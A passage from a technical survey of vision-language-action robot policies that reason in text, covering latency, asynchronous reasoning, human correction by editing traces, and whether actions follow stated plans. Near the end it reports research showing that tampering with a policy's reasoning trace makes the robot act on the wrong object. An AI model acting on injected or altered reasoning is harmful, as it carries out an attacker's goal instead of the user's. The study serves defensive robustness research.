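### The arithmetic for ECoT

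OpenVLA writes 7 tokens per step and ECoT about 350. A rough lower limit on the writing time is

writing time = number of tokens × size of the model / memory speed

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. An RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so reading the whole model for each token takes at least 14 milliseconds. The minimum is therefore about 0.1 seconds for 7 tokens and 4.9 seconds for 350. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measured 5.0 seconds per step for ECoT on this card.

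The slowdown is smaller than the fiftyfold increase in tokens because both policies also spend time processing the image and the prompt. On an RTX 4090, Chen and colleagues measured 3 to 4 Hz without reasoning (about a quarter to a third of a second per step) and 0.3 to 0.5 Hz with it (about two to three seconds per step). Their ECoT policy was faster than the estimate above, so it probably generated fewer than 350 tokens per step.

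Chen and colleagues also say that skipping the text makes a policy about three times faster, but the two speeds they compare come from different hardware. They ran ECoT at 1 to 1.2 Hz on an H100, a data-center GPU, with compiled software and weights stored at one byte each. The plain policy's 3.5 Hz was measured on the RTX 4090 without compilation. When both run on the RTX 4090, the plain policy is 6 to 13 times faster.

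The gap may be smaller on an H100, because compact weights and faster memory mainly speed up text generation. Chen and colleagues also found that compilation did little for policies without reasoning, but they give no figure for such a policy on the H100.

The slowdown varied widely in measurements from 2026. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) found that writing the reasoning took 53% to 70% of the time per call, so leaving it out would make a policy two to three times faster. The gap was much larger in *DualCoT-VLA* (2026). Its vision-language model took 3,156 milliseconds when it reasoned token by token, while a version that reasoned in parallel took 83 milliseconds for the whole decision, including the action.

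For comparison, *IMLE-VLA* (2026) lists speeds of 15 to 25 Hz for different implementations of π0.5 running without written reasoning on an L40S GPU. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) defines 10 Hz as acceptable and 100 Hz as high performance, based on the frame rates of ordinary cameras. The original ECoT policy doesn't come close to 10 Hz, even on a fast GPU.

### What a one-second delay does to a moving arm

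A gripper moving at 20 centimeters per second travels 20 centimeters in a one-second delay. If a cup tips over at the start of that second, the robot can't respond until the end of it.

The robot can instead stand still while it waits, but then the task takes much longer. ECoT predicts one action at a time, so a movement that needs 50 actions involves 50 waits. The waits add up to 50 seconds if each lasts one second, and to more than four minutes if each lasts five.

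Waiting also changes the robot's motion. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that pauses between chunks give the robot different dynamics from those in its training data. For example, a person demonstrating how to strike a match doesn't stop halfway through the stroke, so the training data wouldn't include that pause.

### Keeping the plan fixed or updating it in parallel

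The plan changes slowly, so a policy doesn't need to rewrite it before every action. Zawalski and colleagues tested two ways of reusing it. In the first, the policy rewrote the high-level fields only every five steps and reused the old text in between. In the second, one copy of the policy kept updating those fields while another used the latest version to write the remaining fields and act.

| Version | Success | Gain in speed |
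|---|---|---|
| Everything rewritten at each step | 63% | – |
| High-level fields fixed for five steps | 72% | 24% |
| High-level fields updated by a second copy | 65% | 40% |

These rates come from 25 trials per version. The margin of error on a difference between versions is about 26 points, so the results are too imprecise to rank the three versions or rule out a substantial loss from reusing text. Running the second copy also doubles the computation.

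The speedup is modest because the high-level fields are only part of the trace. A policy that becomes 24% faster by skipping some fields in four of every five steps was spending about a quarter of its time on those fields. The object boxes take up much more. The variant that puts the boxes right after the plan can also keep the boxes fixed between steps, which made it 30% to 50% faster. However, a box stops being correct as soon as the object moves.

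### Fast ECoT: writing the fields at the same time

Duan and colleagues found that, on average, only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next in 1,110 annotated episodes from BridgeData V2. Their method uses this stability to remove the dependence between fields. It works with an existing ECoT policy without further training.

Let cₜ be the image and instruction at step t, and rᵢ,ₜ the i-th field of the trace. ECoT writes each field after the earlier fields of the same trace:

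rᵢ,ₜ ~ p(rᵢ | cₜ, r₁,ₜ, …, rᵢ₋₁,ₜ)

Fast ECoT replaces those earlier fields with their versions from the previous step:

rᵢ,ₜ ~ p(rᵢ | cₜ, r₁,ₜ₋₁, …, rᵢ₋₁,ₜ₋₁)

All the text on the right now exists before the step begins, so the GPU can generate every field and the action at the same time. The delay then depends on the length of the longest field instead of the combined length of all fields. If the longest field, the object list, takes 120 of 350 tokens, generating the fields in parallel could make the policy at most about three times faster.

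The fields differ greatly in length. A gripper position may need fewer than 20 tokens and an object list more than 120, so simple batching wastes computation by padding every field to the length of the longest. Duan and colleagues use continuous batching, which starts the next request as soon as a field finishes and frees its place in the batch.

An asynchronous version reduces the delay further. The action takes only about seven tokens, so the robot moves as soon as the action is ready, while the reasoning fields are generated in the background and replace the stored text when they finish.

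Duan and colleagues compared these methods on one RTX 4090, with 400 trials per method in LIBERO and 180 on a real Franka arm:

| Method | LIBERO success | LIBERO time per step | Real-robot success | Real-robot time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 70.3% | 5.0 s | 64.0% | 5.6 s |
| High-level fields fixed for five steps | 66.5% | 3.5 s | 47.8% | 4.3 s |
| High-level fields updated in parallel | 71.0% | 3.7 s | 62.8% | 4.2 s |
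| ECoT with compressed weights | 75.3% | 2.2 s | 62.2% | 2.4 s |
| Fast ECoT | 80.0% | 2.2 s | 63.3% | 2.5 s |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 77.5% | 0.7 s | 70.0% | 0.7 s |

Fast ECoT reports up to 7.5 times lower latency than ECoT, with most of the reduction coming from its asynchronous version. Without asynchronous execution, it is about as fast as ECoT with compressed weights, and compressing weights is a standard technique that leaves the reasoning process unchanged.

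In LIBERO, both versions of Fast ECoT raised average success, mainly on the long tasks, where success rose from 45% to 69%. Duan and colleagues suggest that reading the previous step's text makes the reasoning more consistent over time. On the real robot, the version that waits for its text scored 0.7 points lower than ECoT and the asynchronous version scored 6 points higher, but both differences are within the margin of error, about 10 points.

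In the asynchronous version, the policy also bases each action on the previous movement phrase rather than one written for the current image. If that phrase was "move down" and the gripper has just reached the cup, the policy has to detect this from the image and disregard the phrase. By Duan and colleagues' measure, actions in this version generally depended less on the reasoning.

At 0.7 seconds per step, the policy still runs at only about 1.4 Hz, and the time varies a lot between steps. The tests did not use action chunks, which would let the robot make several movements per call.

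### Reasoning only when it is needed

A robot that reasons only a few times per task can write longer traces for the same total delay. In *OneTwoVLA*, Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to decide when to reason. At each step, the model reads the current images, the instruction, its latest trace and the images from when it wrote that trace. It then outputs one of two special tokens. One starts a new trace that replaces the old one, and the other starts an action chunk based on the existing trace.

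The policy learns this choice from its training data. For each demonstration, Gemini 2.5 processed 32 frames and marked the moments when the robot had just finished a subtask. At those moments, the policy learns to reason if its text is out of date and to act once it has updated the text. At all other moments, it learns to act. In one cooking task, human annotators judged 81.5% of the marked intervals correct. The developers also added examples in which the robot makes a mistake or a person interrupts.

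OneTwoVLA succeeded in 87% of 60 trials on three long tasks, such as cooking tomato and egg. Its success rate was 30 percentage points higher than that of π0 and 24 points higher than that of a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the next step at fixed intervals. On the cooking task, it took the same total time as π0, which never reasons. The robot still pauses for two to three seconds whenever it writes a reasoning trace, which is acceptable between subtasks but not while an object is slipping from the gripper.

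Lin, Nai and colleagues chose by hand when reasoning should happen and suggest reinforcement learning as an improvement. *When Should a Robot Think?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make this choice for a robot that delivers objects. The robot receives 1 point for a delivery and loses λ points for every second of delay. If λ were 0.05, the robot would lose 0.15 points during a three-second call to a language model, so the call would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of delivery by more than 15 percentage points.

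#### Act, think or abstain

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, base the decision on how familiar the task looks. Before the robot moves, their method combines the VLA's internal vectors for the image and the instruction into one vector z. It compares z with three clusters of vectors from tasks the robot completed successfully. With μₖ as the center of cluster k and Σₖ as its spread in each direction, the score is the distance to the nearest cluster:

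score = minₖ √((z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ))

A small network uses the score to select one of three responses. The robot acts at once if the task looks familiar and refuses if it looks very unfamiliar. For tasks in between, the VLM describes the scene and lists subgoals, and software adds this text to the instruction. The method then recomputes the score, and the robot either acts or refuses.

The method delays the first action by 0.5 seconds if the robot acts directly and 1.6 seconds if it reasons first. Afterward, the policy runs at its normal speed. Over 720 simulated episodes per policy, the method added 23 successes for SmolVLA, a small VLA, and 48 for π0. SmolVLA's gain is only 3 percentage points and could be due to chance.

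Most of the time savings came from refusals. On tasks with large changes, SmolVLA often ran for more than 150 seconds before failing, while the new method usually stopped it within seconds. In simulation, 641 of 682 refusals prevented a failure. Refusing can make a robot safer and save time, but it doesn't make written reasoning faster.

The method also decides only once per episode, so it can't add reasoning if someone moves an object later. The researchers had few real examples of tasks that need reasoning, so they created artificial ones by blending the vectors of successful and failed attempts.

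### A slow reasoner beside a fast controller

The remaining option is to let the robot move while it reasons. Action chunks make this possible, because the robot can carry out the rest of one chunk while the policy computes the next. But the new chunk may not continue the old one's motion. If the old chunk was taking the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, switching between them causes a violent jerk.

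Black, Galliker and Levine solve this with real-time chunking. If computing a new chunk takes d control steps, the robot will execute the next d actions of the old chunk in the meantime, so the method fixes those actions and generates the rest of the new chunk to continue smoothly from them. On six tasks with a two-armed robot, adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay didn't make π0.5 slower at completing tasks with this method. When the robot paused between chunks instead, it got steadily slower as the delay grew.

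This can cover a delay d of at most H/2, where H is the number of actions in a chunk. π0.5 predicts 50 actions at 50 Hz, so the longest wait is half a second. An ECoT trace that takes a full second even on an H100 wouldn't fit. A longer chunk would cover it, but the robot would then follow older predictions.

Many systems therefore run the reasoning as a separate process, as ARC does with its background VLM. In *Guide, Think, Act* (2026), a fast action head reads the current camera image and the latest stored reasoning, so it never waits for new text. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a robot policy with a reasoning agent. Its median time per successful LIBERO episode was 55 seconds, compared with 2.1 and 2.3 minutes for two agents that controlled the robot directly.

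TacitVLA uses a similar schedule within one model. Its action head never reads the current reasoning, so on most tasks the robot can skip the text altogether. On tasks that require memory, such as counting button presses, the model still has to record each subtask for later. It writes that record while the robot moves, and the time per call becomes

T = T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

Here T_action is the time needed to compute the action, T_reason the time to write the text and T_exec the time the robot takes to carry out the chunk. If the movement takes 1 second, text that takes 0.8 seconds adds no delay, and text that takes 1.3 seconds adds 0.3 seconds. Lu, You and colleagues report up to 1.7 times lower latency on memory tasks, with success rates that match those of a version that waits for its text.

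### Stale reasoning

Reasoning becomes stale when the scene changes after the policy receives its image. Suppose a system writes continuously in the background and takes one second per text. The image used for each text is already one second old when the text is finished, and the robot uses that text for another second until the next one is ready. By then, the robot may be acting on a view that is two seconds old.

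How quickly reasoning goes out of date depends on its content. "Put the dishes in the sink" stays correct for minutes, a box around a cup is correct only until the cup moves, and "move left" may be correct for only a fraction of a second. Fast ECoT's asynchronous version fell furthest behind the version that waits for its reasoning on the LIBERO suite that varies the objects, scoring 75% compared with 83%. Duan and colleagues suspect that outdated object positions caused the drop, but with 100 trials each, the difference could be chance.

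The clearest measured loss is in their real-robot test, where keeping the high-level fields fixed for five steps lowered success from 64.0% to 47.8%. At 4.3 seconds per step, some of that text was more than 15 seconds old. Updating the same fields in parallel barely lowered success, so frequent updates may be enough to avoid this loss. The earlier test by Zawalski and colleagues found no loss from the five-step version, but it was too small to contradict this result.

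In a cooking task run by Lin, Nai and colleagues, the oil bottle sometimes slipped from the gripper. The warning from the separate reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came only after the arm had reached the pouring position, where the policy had little training in how to recover. OneTwoVLA detected the slip without a separate reasoner and tightened its grip. Across two tasks, OneTwoVLA recovered from 8 of 10 errors and the slower system from 7 of 12, but there were too few errors to establish a difference.

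Training can make a controller work better with old information. In *Acting While Understanding*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained action modules on hidden states from up to about one second earlier, together with the robot's current state and recent actions. With this method, the action module of a VLA called UniVLA produced 35.6 predictions per second instead of 3.4. Its LIBERO score fell from 95.2% to 93.8%, but its success rate on real robots rose from 78.3% to 93.3% over 60 trials. Developers could train a policy on outdated text in the same way, though Yan and colleagues tested only hidden states.

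Another way to reduce the delay is to pass on reasoning before it is complete. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) describes a navigation system in which the slow reasoning model updates the fast planner after every token, so the planner doesn't have to rely on the previous conclusion until the next one is finished.

Most benchmarks can't measure how much reasoning delay hurts performance. LIBERO's simulator normally waits for the next action, so nothing moves while a policy reasons, and a five-second delay doesn't lower its success rate. A direct test would move an object at a set time after the policy captures its image and vary the delay before the new text arrives. None of these studies ran such a test with written reasoning.

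## Whether people can correct a robot by editing its text

An onlooker can often describe a robot's mistake in one sentence, such as "the cup is further forward". To fix it, people usually have to steer the arm themselves, which takes equipment and practice. A policy that bases its actions on text offers an easier way. A person replaces the text z with a corrected version z′, and the policy computes its next action from the new text:

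a ~ p(a | z′, o, l)

The person supplies the knowledge the policy lacks, and the policy still controls the robot's movements. This works only if the policy follows text that it would not have generated in that situation.

### The ECoT correction test

Zawalski and colleagues tested this kind of correction on the tasks that were hardest for their ECoT policy: putting a mushroom in a cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that isn't yellow. Without human help, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts.

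In the new trials, a person could interrupt the robot once per attempt with a correction in ordinary language, such as "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT then rewrote the reasoning trace to match the correction. The policy used the new trace for five steps before writing its own again. The success rate rose by 48 percentage points, to 80%.

One of these corrections concerned the mushroom task described earlier, in which the trace put the cup below the arm instead of in front of the gripper. ChatGPT received the instruction, the old trace, the remark and five examples of rewritten traces. A rewrite in the style of those examples would change only the movement:

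| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TASK | Put the mushroom in the white cup | Unchanged |
| PLAN | Reach the mushroom; grasp it; carry it to the cup; release it inside | Unchanged |
| SUBTASK | The mushroom is picked up, so move to the cup | Unchanged |
| Reason for MOVE | The cup is below the arm | The cup is in front of the gripper |
| MOVE | Move down | Move forward |

ChatGPT's prompt contained no camera image, so it had to take the person's word for where the cup was.

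OpenVLA and RT-2-X got the same help, but they write no reasoning trace, so ChatGPT rewrote their instruction to include the person's remark. Neither benefited as much. The comparison matters because the person also chose when to interrupt, and good timing alone could have helped any policy.

The results probably differed because the ECoT policy was trained on this kind of text. About 3% of its labeled training steps included the phrase "move forward", each followed by a matching action. The other two policies probably weren't trained on instructions that describe where the cup is relative to the gripper.

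The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers chose these tasks because the policy had done badly on them, so its score would probably have risen somewhat on a second try without any help. That effect is unlikely to explain most of the 48-point gain.

### Correcting the commands in a hierarchy

Hierarchical policies are well suited to text corrections because one part already takes commands in words. With RT-H, the operator sees the movement phrase the model has chosen, presses a key to interrupt, and types a replacement such as "move arm left". The model then computes its actions from the new phrase. *RT-H* reports near-perfect success on eight difficult tasks with these corrections, compared with 40% without them. The model could often follow phrases that were not in its training data for the task.

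The developers also collected 30 successful corrected episodes per task and used them to retrain RT-H to choose better phrases, leaving out the actions from those episodes. Its success rate without help rose from 40% to 63%. They corrected RT-2 by remote control, also for 30 episodes per task, and its success rate fell from 25% to 13% after retraining. They suspect that the remote-control movements differed too much from those in RT-2's training data. If each model had ten attempts per task, as in the main experiment, RT-H's gain is well outside the margin of error, while RT-2's drop is about equal to it.

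Corrections to RT-H can still fail when the robot moves inaccurately. If the operator enters "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, fixing the error in words can take longer than steering the arm by hand.

#### Learning from spoken corrections

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, let people correct a two-armed robot by voice. A person says "stop" and then gives a command, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". The command goes straight to the low-level policy, in place of the one from the high-level policy:

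command = the person's words during a correction, otherwise the high-level policy's choice

The system saves each correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for human reaction time. The developers then fine-tune the high-level policy on these examples and leave the low-level policy unchanged. Nobody has to demonstrate the movements again, because the low-level policy can already perform them.

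The table shows the gains in success over the original system, in percentage points. Each range covers the successive stages of a task, such as packing one, two and three items.

| Task | With live corrections | After fine-tuning, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a plastic bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Preparing trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Each result comes from 20 trials, so any one of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction. Before fine-tuning, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections, even though its original training data included them. Afterward, it output commands to open the gripper wider before trying a grasp again, or to wiggle an object that had caught on the bag.

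These corrections worked because the low-level policy had been trained to follow them. While recording demonstrations, operators named each skill aloud, including their recoveries from mistakes. They also watched early versions of the robot, noted the corrections they wanted to give, and recorded demonstrations of those. Success with live corrections was still far from perfect, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress requires a better low-level policy.

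#### Interruptions in Hi Robot

In Hi Robot, the user talks to the high-level policy, which chooses a suitable command. It normally chooses a new command every second, but it also does so as soon as the user speaks. If the user says "that's not trash" while the robot is holding a bowl, the high-level policy can use the camera images to identify what "that" refers to, and the robot puts the bowl back down.

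Robot recordings contain few user remarks like "this is not trash", so the developers had a VLM invent some. They gave it the images and the name of the skill the robot performed next, and it wrote something a user might have said to prompt that skill. A version of the system trained without these examples ignored such remarks.

*Hi Robot* reports tests on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task and method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fit the scene and the user's wishes. On average, Hi Robot's accuracy was more than 40% higher than GPT-4o's in the same role. The low-level policy by itself did not react to remarks made during a task. But it carried out commands typed by an expert almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong command.

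### Richer commands

A correction can also fail because the policy can follow too few kinds of instruction. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that was told to reach for a hammer but reached for a toy mushroom instead. A VLM supervising the robot can recognize the mistake, but if the policy can follow only subtask commands, the VLM can do little except repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot makes the same mistake again.

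They therefore trained policies on commands that specified whole tasks, subtasks, simple movements, points in the image, paths for the gripper, or combinations of these. AI models generated nearly 2 million of these commands for BridgeData V2, which originally had about 38,000 task labels. In the hammer example, the VLM could now command the robot to move right and up to the hammer's handle.

To test how much this could achieve, the researchers had a person give the commands to a real WidowX arm. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they could not steer every movement. When they could use every kind of command, they solved nearly every task.

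Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the policy can reach for a marked spot without having learned the object's name. Simple movements worked best for tasks that depended on spatial relations. Subtasks weren't best in any category, but they were reliable for the familiar parts of a task.

An off-the-shelf VLM, Gemini 3.0, also did better with the full range of commands than with subtasks alone. Its input included its earlier commands and their results, so it could change its approach. When pointing at a banana sent the robot to the wrong banana, Gemini switched to movement commands.

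### Which errors a sentence can fix

A person can correct a wrong object or a wrong step by naming the right one in the trace. A missed grasp is harder to correct this way because the trace may contain no error. It may correctly state that the cup is below the gripper and that the robot should move down and close its fingers, and the fingers may still close two centimeters too high.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, estimated how common these errors are. They trained OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 40 LIBERO tasks, tested them on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, and classified every instruction on which a policy failed at least once:

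| Failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | What a person would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a description such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% | The right target |
| Took the wrong object | 25% | 22% | The right target |
| Reached the target but misjudged distance or force | 23% | 22% | The size of the adjustment |
| Gave up after the first step | 5% | 7% | The rest of the plan |

More than 70% of the failing instructions therefore involved a wrong target or an incomplete plan, which a person can describe in words. The figures are approximate because a single person did the labeling. They also don't show that editing the text would have worked, since neither policy generated written reasoning in these tests.

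For errors of distance and force, Kwon and colleagues bypass the policy's understanding of language. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converts it into a small adjustment δ, which software adds to the policy's own action during that interval:

corrected action = a + δ

Moving the base of a real arm caused π0.5 to miss its grasps. Reusing one corrective sentence for each series of failed trials raised success from 10 to 30 of 30 attempts in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 of 30 with a new one. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 of 30, because a directional correction can't supply a missing plan. When GPT-5 mini wrote the corrections from the same videos, it fixed none of the simulated failures.

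The boundary is less strict for policies trained on small movements. In the *Yell At Your Robot* experiments, the instruction "move to the left" sometimes turned a failed grasp into a successful one.

A correction can also come too late. Suppose a robot is already carrying the cream cheese when someone says they wanted the milk. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on RoboThink that the right instruction may not be enough at this stage, because the policy can follow it only from situations covered by its training. Few demonstrations of fetching milk begin with cream cheese in the gripper.

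### Whether the policy obeys a sentence it would not have written

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) separates two requirements, "correctability" (whether the reasoning can be improved) and "actionability" (whether the improved reasoning changes behavior in the intended direction). In one example, a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5 continued through a turn under its own reasoning but slowed down when given text stating that the left-turn arrow was yellow. Other policies may behave the same way as before even when given an accurate trace.

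In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this second requirement on policies that don't write reasoning. They collected failed attempts at simulated WidowX tasks and had a Gemini model write a specific correction for each. They checked 50 of the corrections by hand, and 44 matched the actual failure. They then repeated each failed attempt from the same starting position in three ways: with new random noise and no advice, with the correction added to the instruction, and with the opposite advice added instead.

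| Policies | Failed attempts | Success with a plain retry | With the correction | With the opposite advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs built to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| All five, retrained on instructions for each segment | 963 | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

The plain retry had an advantage because the other two conditions reused the random noise from the failed attempt. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. For the released models in the first two rows, good advice was not clearly better than the opposite advice for any single policy.

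Park and colleagues suspect the training data is responsible. A robot recording usually has one instruction for the whole episode, so a policy can treat it as a label for the task and never learn how words relate to movements. The researchers used the ECoT annotations of BridgeData V2 to write a separate instruction for each segment and retrained all five policies. The arm then moved in the stated direction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for policies retrained on the original instructions. Chance would give 50%.

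The retrained policies followed instructions more closely, but this did not reliably raise success or extend to new kinds of instructions. They grasped the specified end of a carrot no more often than chance. When instructions described a way around an invisible barrier, every successful attempt went over it instead. The training instructions mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects or which side to approach from.

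Training data helps explain why editing works well in some systems and hardly at all in others. The ECoT policy, RT-H and the robot in *Yell At Your Robot* had all trained on the kinds of phrases that people later used to correct them. A developer who wants users to be able to correct a robot has to include such phrases in its training.

### When the new sentence is wrong

If a policy follows corrections to its text, it will also follow mistakes in that text. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in DeepThinkVLA, which writes a reasoning trace before each action chunk. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO's goal suite, which share one scene, so the robot can identify the task only from words. They replaced object names in the instruction, the trace or both, and ran 600 simulated episodes per condition.

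When the instruction named the wrong object and the policy reasoned from it, success fell by 85.8 percentage points. Supplying the correct reasoning trace with the same wrong instruction recovered 47.8 of those points. When the instruction was correct and only the trace was wrong, success fell by 20.8 points. In one episode, the user asked the robot to turn on the stove, but the altered trace referred to a cream cheese box, and the robot lifted the box.

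Trinh and colleagues conclude that the same property lets people repair a robot's behavior through its trace and lets attackers corrupt it. An attacker who can change the text before the policy computes its action does not need to touch the robot or its camera. The danger is probably smaller when the scene already makes the task clear, and in their tests wrong traces harmed performance mainly in the goal suite.

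A user's honest mistake can also enter the robot's reasoning the same way. In the ECoT test, ChatGPT would have passed on a false remark about the cup as readily as a true one, though the false trace would have lasted only five steps. A high-level policy that receives camera images, like Hi Robot's, could in principle detect that a remark doesn't match the scene and ask the user about it before the arm moves.

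## Whether the robot's actions carry out its stated plan

Correcting a robot's text helps only if the robot then does what the text describes. Plan-following is the property that the robot's actions bring about what its text announces. It is separate from whether the plan is right, meaning that carrying it out would serve the user's request. Suppose a user asks a robot to put the alphabet soup in a basket:

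| Plan | Followed? | Written subtask | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Pick up the soup | Picks up the soup |
| Right | No | Pick up the soup | Picks up the cream cheese |
| Wrong | Yes | Pick up the cream cheese | Picks up the cream cheese |
| Wrong | No | Pick up the cream cheese | Picks up the soup |

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot's actions followed its stated plan. If a robot told to pick up the soup picks up the cream cheese instead, it may have planned badly and need better reasoning, or moved badly and need better control. If it writes "cream cheese" but picks up the soup, the attempt counts as a success, and making the robot follow its text more closely would make it fail.

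In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged 150 outputs of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on whether the reasoning was reliable and, separately, whether the planned path matched it. The reasoning was unreliable in 50 outputs, usually because it cited something that wasn't in the scene, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100, the planned path didn't match the text. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did match. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

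They also tested whether software could detect the mismatches. This is difficult because a car that keeps its lane on a bend also moves sideways. Given only the path's coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. When it also received the path's position relative to the lane, it caught 21 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms.

### Correct plans, failed actions

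In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that planned correctly but did not always carry out its plans. They fine-tuned π0 with OneTwoVLA's method, so the policy alternates between writing and acting. Each time it writes, it lists the whole plan, the steps already done and the next step. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the demonstrations into steps, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

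After training on ten long LIBERO tasks, the policy wrote a correct plan every time it was tested on them, yet it failed in 8% of attempts, so those failures must have happened in execution. Planning is easy on these tasks because instructions such as "put both the alphabet soup and the cream cheese box in the basket" already contain most of the plan, so the perfect plans don't show that planning is solved in general.

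Wu and colleagues define the gap between the written subgoal z and the outcome as

misalignment = −E[R(future observations, z)]

R measures whether the observations that follow satisfy the subgoal. E averages over the randomness in the policy's actions and the physical world. If R is 1 for an achieved subgoal and 0 otherwise, a policy that achieves 80% of its stated subgoals scores −0.8, and one that achieves all of them scores −1.

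Ordinary imitation training minimizes the difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions, not this quantity. An action that closes the gripper one centimeter too far to the left may differ only slightly from the demonstrated one and still miss the can.

### SEAL: simulate several attempts, then choose

The researchers' method, called SEAL, leaves the trained policy unchanged and selects among its actions at run time:

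1. The policy writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate action sequences for that step. They differ because action generation is partly random.
3. Ten copies of the simulator carry out the sequences and supply the new camera images that the policy needs to continue. Each sequence ends when the policy outputs the token that starts new reasoning.
4. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, receives the written step, an image from the start of the task and images of the simulated result. It judges whether the step succeeded, and the robot executes the first sequence that passes.

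Wu and colleagues compared SEAL with the same policy without this check, with plain π0, and with V-GPS. V-GPS is an earlier method that also samples several actions but ranks them by a learned estimate of future success. All the policies below were trained on the full LIBERO-100 dataset, and each attempted every task 50 times.

| Test | π0 | V-GPS | Reasoning without the check | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
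| Familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New camera view and background | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of skills | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

Checking outcomes raised success by 8 points on familiar tasks and 15 on new combinations. Both gains were well outside the margin of error. V-GPS did poorly on the new combinations because its estimates were too high there, while GPT-4o could still detect whether the soup was in the gripper.

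#### When more samples help

If each candidate achieves the subgoal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K candidates works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a policy succeeds at a step 30% of the time, ten candidates have a 97% chance of including at least one good sequence. At a 1% success rate, the chance is about 10%. SEAL therefore helps most when the policy can perform a step, but unreliably.

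SEAL raised the success rate for putting cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket from 30% to 82%. When the items were milk and butter, the policy never succeeded without SEAL's check and succeeded only 4% of the time with it. Increasing the number of candidates from one to ten raised success on new combinations by 15 percentage points overall, with diminishing returns.

More training data also made the check more useful. SEAL's published average was 16% with the smallest dataset, 26% with the middle one and 53% with the largest, though these averages cover different sets of tasks. On the two tasks common to all three, it averaged 16%, 7% and 71%. With the smallest dataset, SEAL did no better than the unchecked policy (16% against 18%), presumably because few of the candidates were any good.

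#### The cost, and the missing simulator

With ten candidates, the average computation time per step rose from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Some pauses were much longer, because the robot can't start a subtask until at least one candidate has passed, and a single GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds. GPT-4o also made mistakes when objects hid one another or when it had to judge whether the gripper was touching something.

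The larger obstacle is that SEAL has to predict the outcomes of candidate actions before the robot acts. In these experiments, the predictions came from copies of the simulator used for testing, so they were essentially exact. In effect, the robot got up to ten tries at each subtask and kept one that worked, whereas a real robot can't undo a failed attempt.

Wu and colleagues suggest using a digital twin (a simulated copy of the actual scene) or a learned world model, but they tested neither. A learned model would have to predict images for an entire subtask, with each action depending on the predicted image before it. Small errors could add up until the robot chose a sequence of actions that works only in the prediction.

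Another option is to use the predictor only in training. Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, did this for a policy that plans in video. They started with a Cosmos3 policy, which often generated video of the task being completed alongside actions that would not complete it. A separate world model, Ctrl-World, predicted the result of the actions, and reinforcement learning rewarded actions whose predicted result resembled the video. Training changed only the part of the network that produces actions, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by generating videos that were easier to match.

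On four tasks with a real UR5 arm, including closing a laptop and stacking cups, the average success rate rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, while π0.5 averaged 61.4%. The extra training required no practice on a robot. But the reward also depended on comparing the final predicted frame with a picture of the finished task, so some of the gain may come from learning the goal directly rather than from following the video.

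### CoRAct: training the actions to match the text

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to written reasoning in *From Reasoning to Action*. Their method, CoRAct, uses text that software can check against the robot's motion. Each reasoning trace contains the intended movement (translation, rotation and gripper state) and a waypoint, the pixel where the gripper should end up.

One network learns to write this text, generate actions from it, and predict the camera image those actions would result in. The image predictor never receives the text. If it did, it could draw the gripper at the stated waypoint whatever the actions were.

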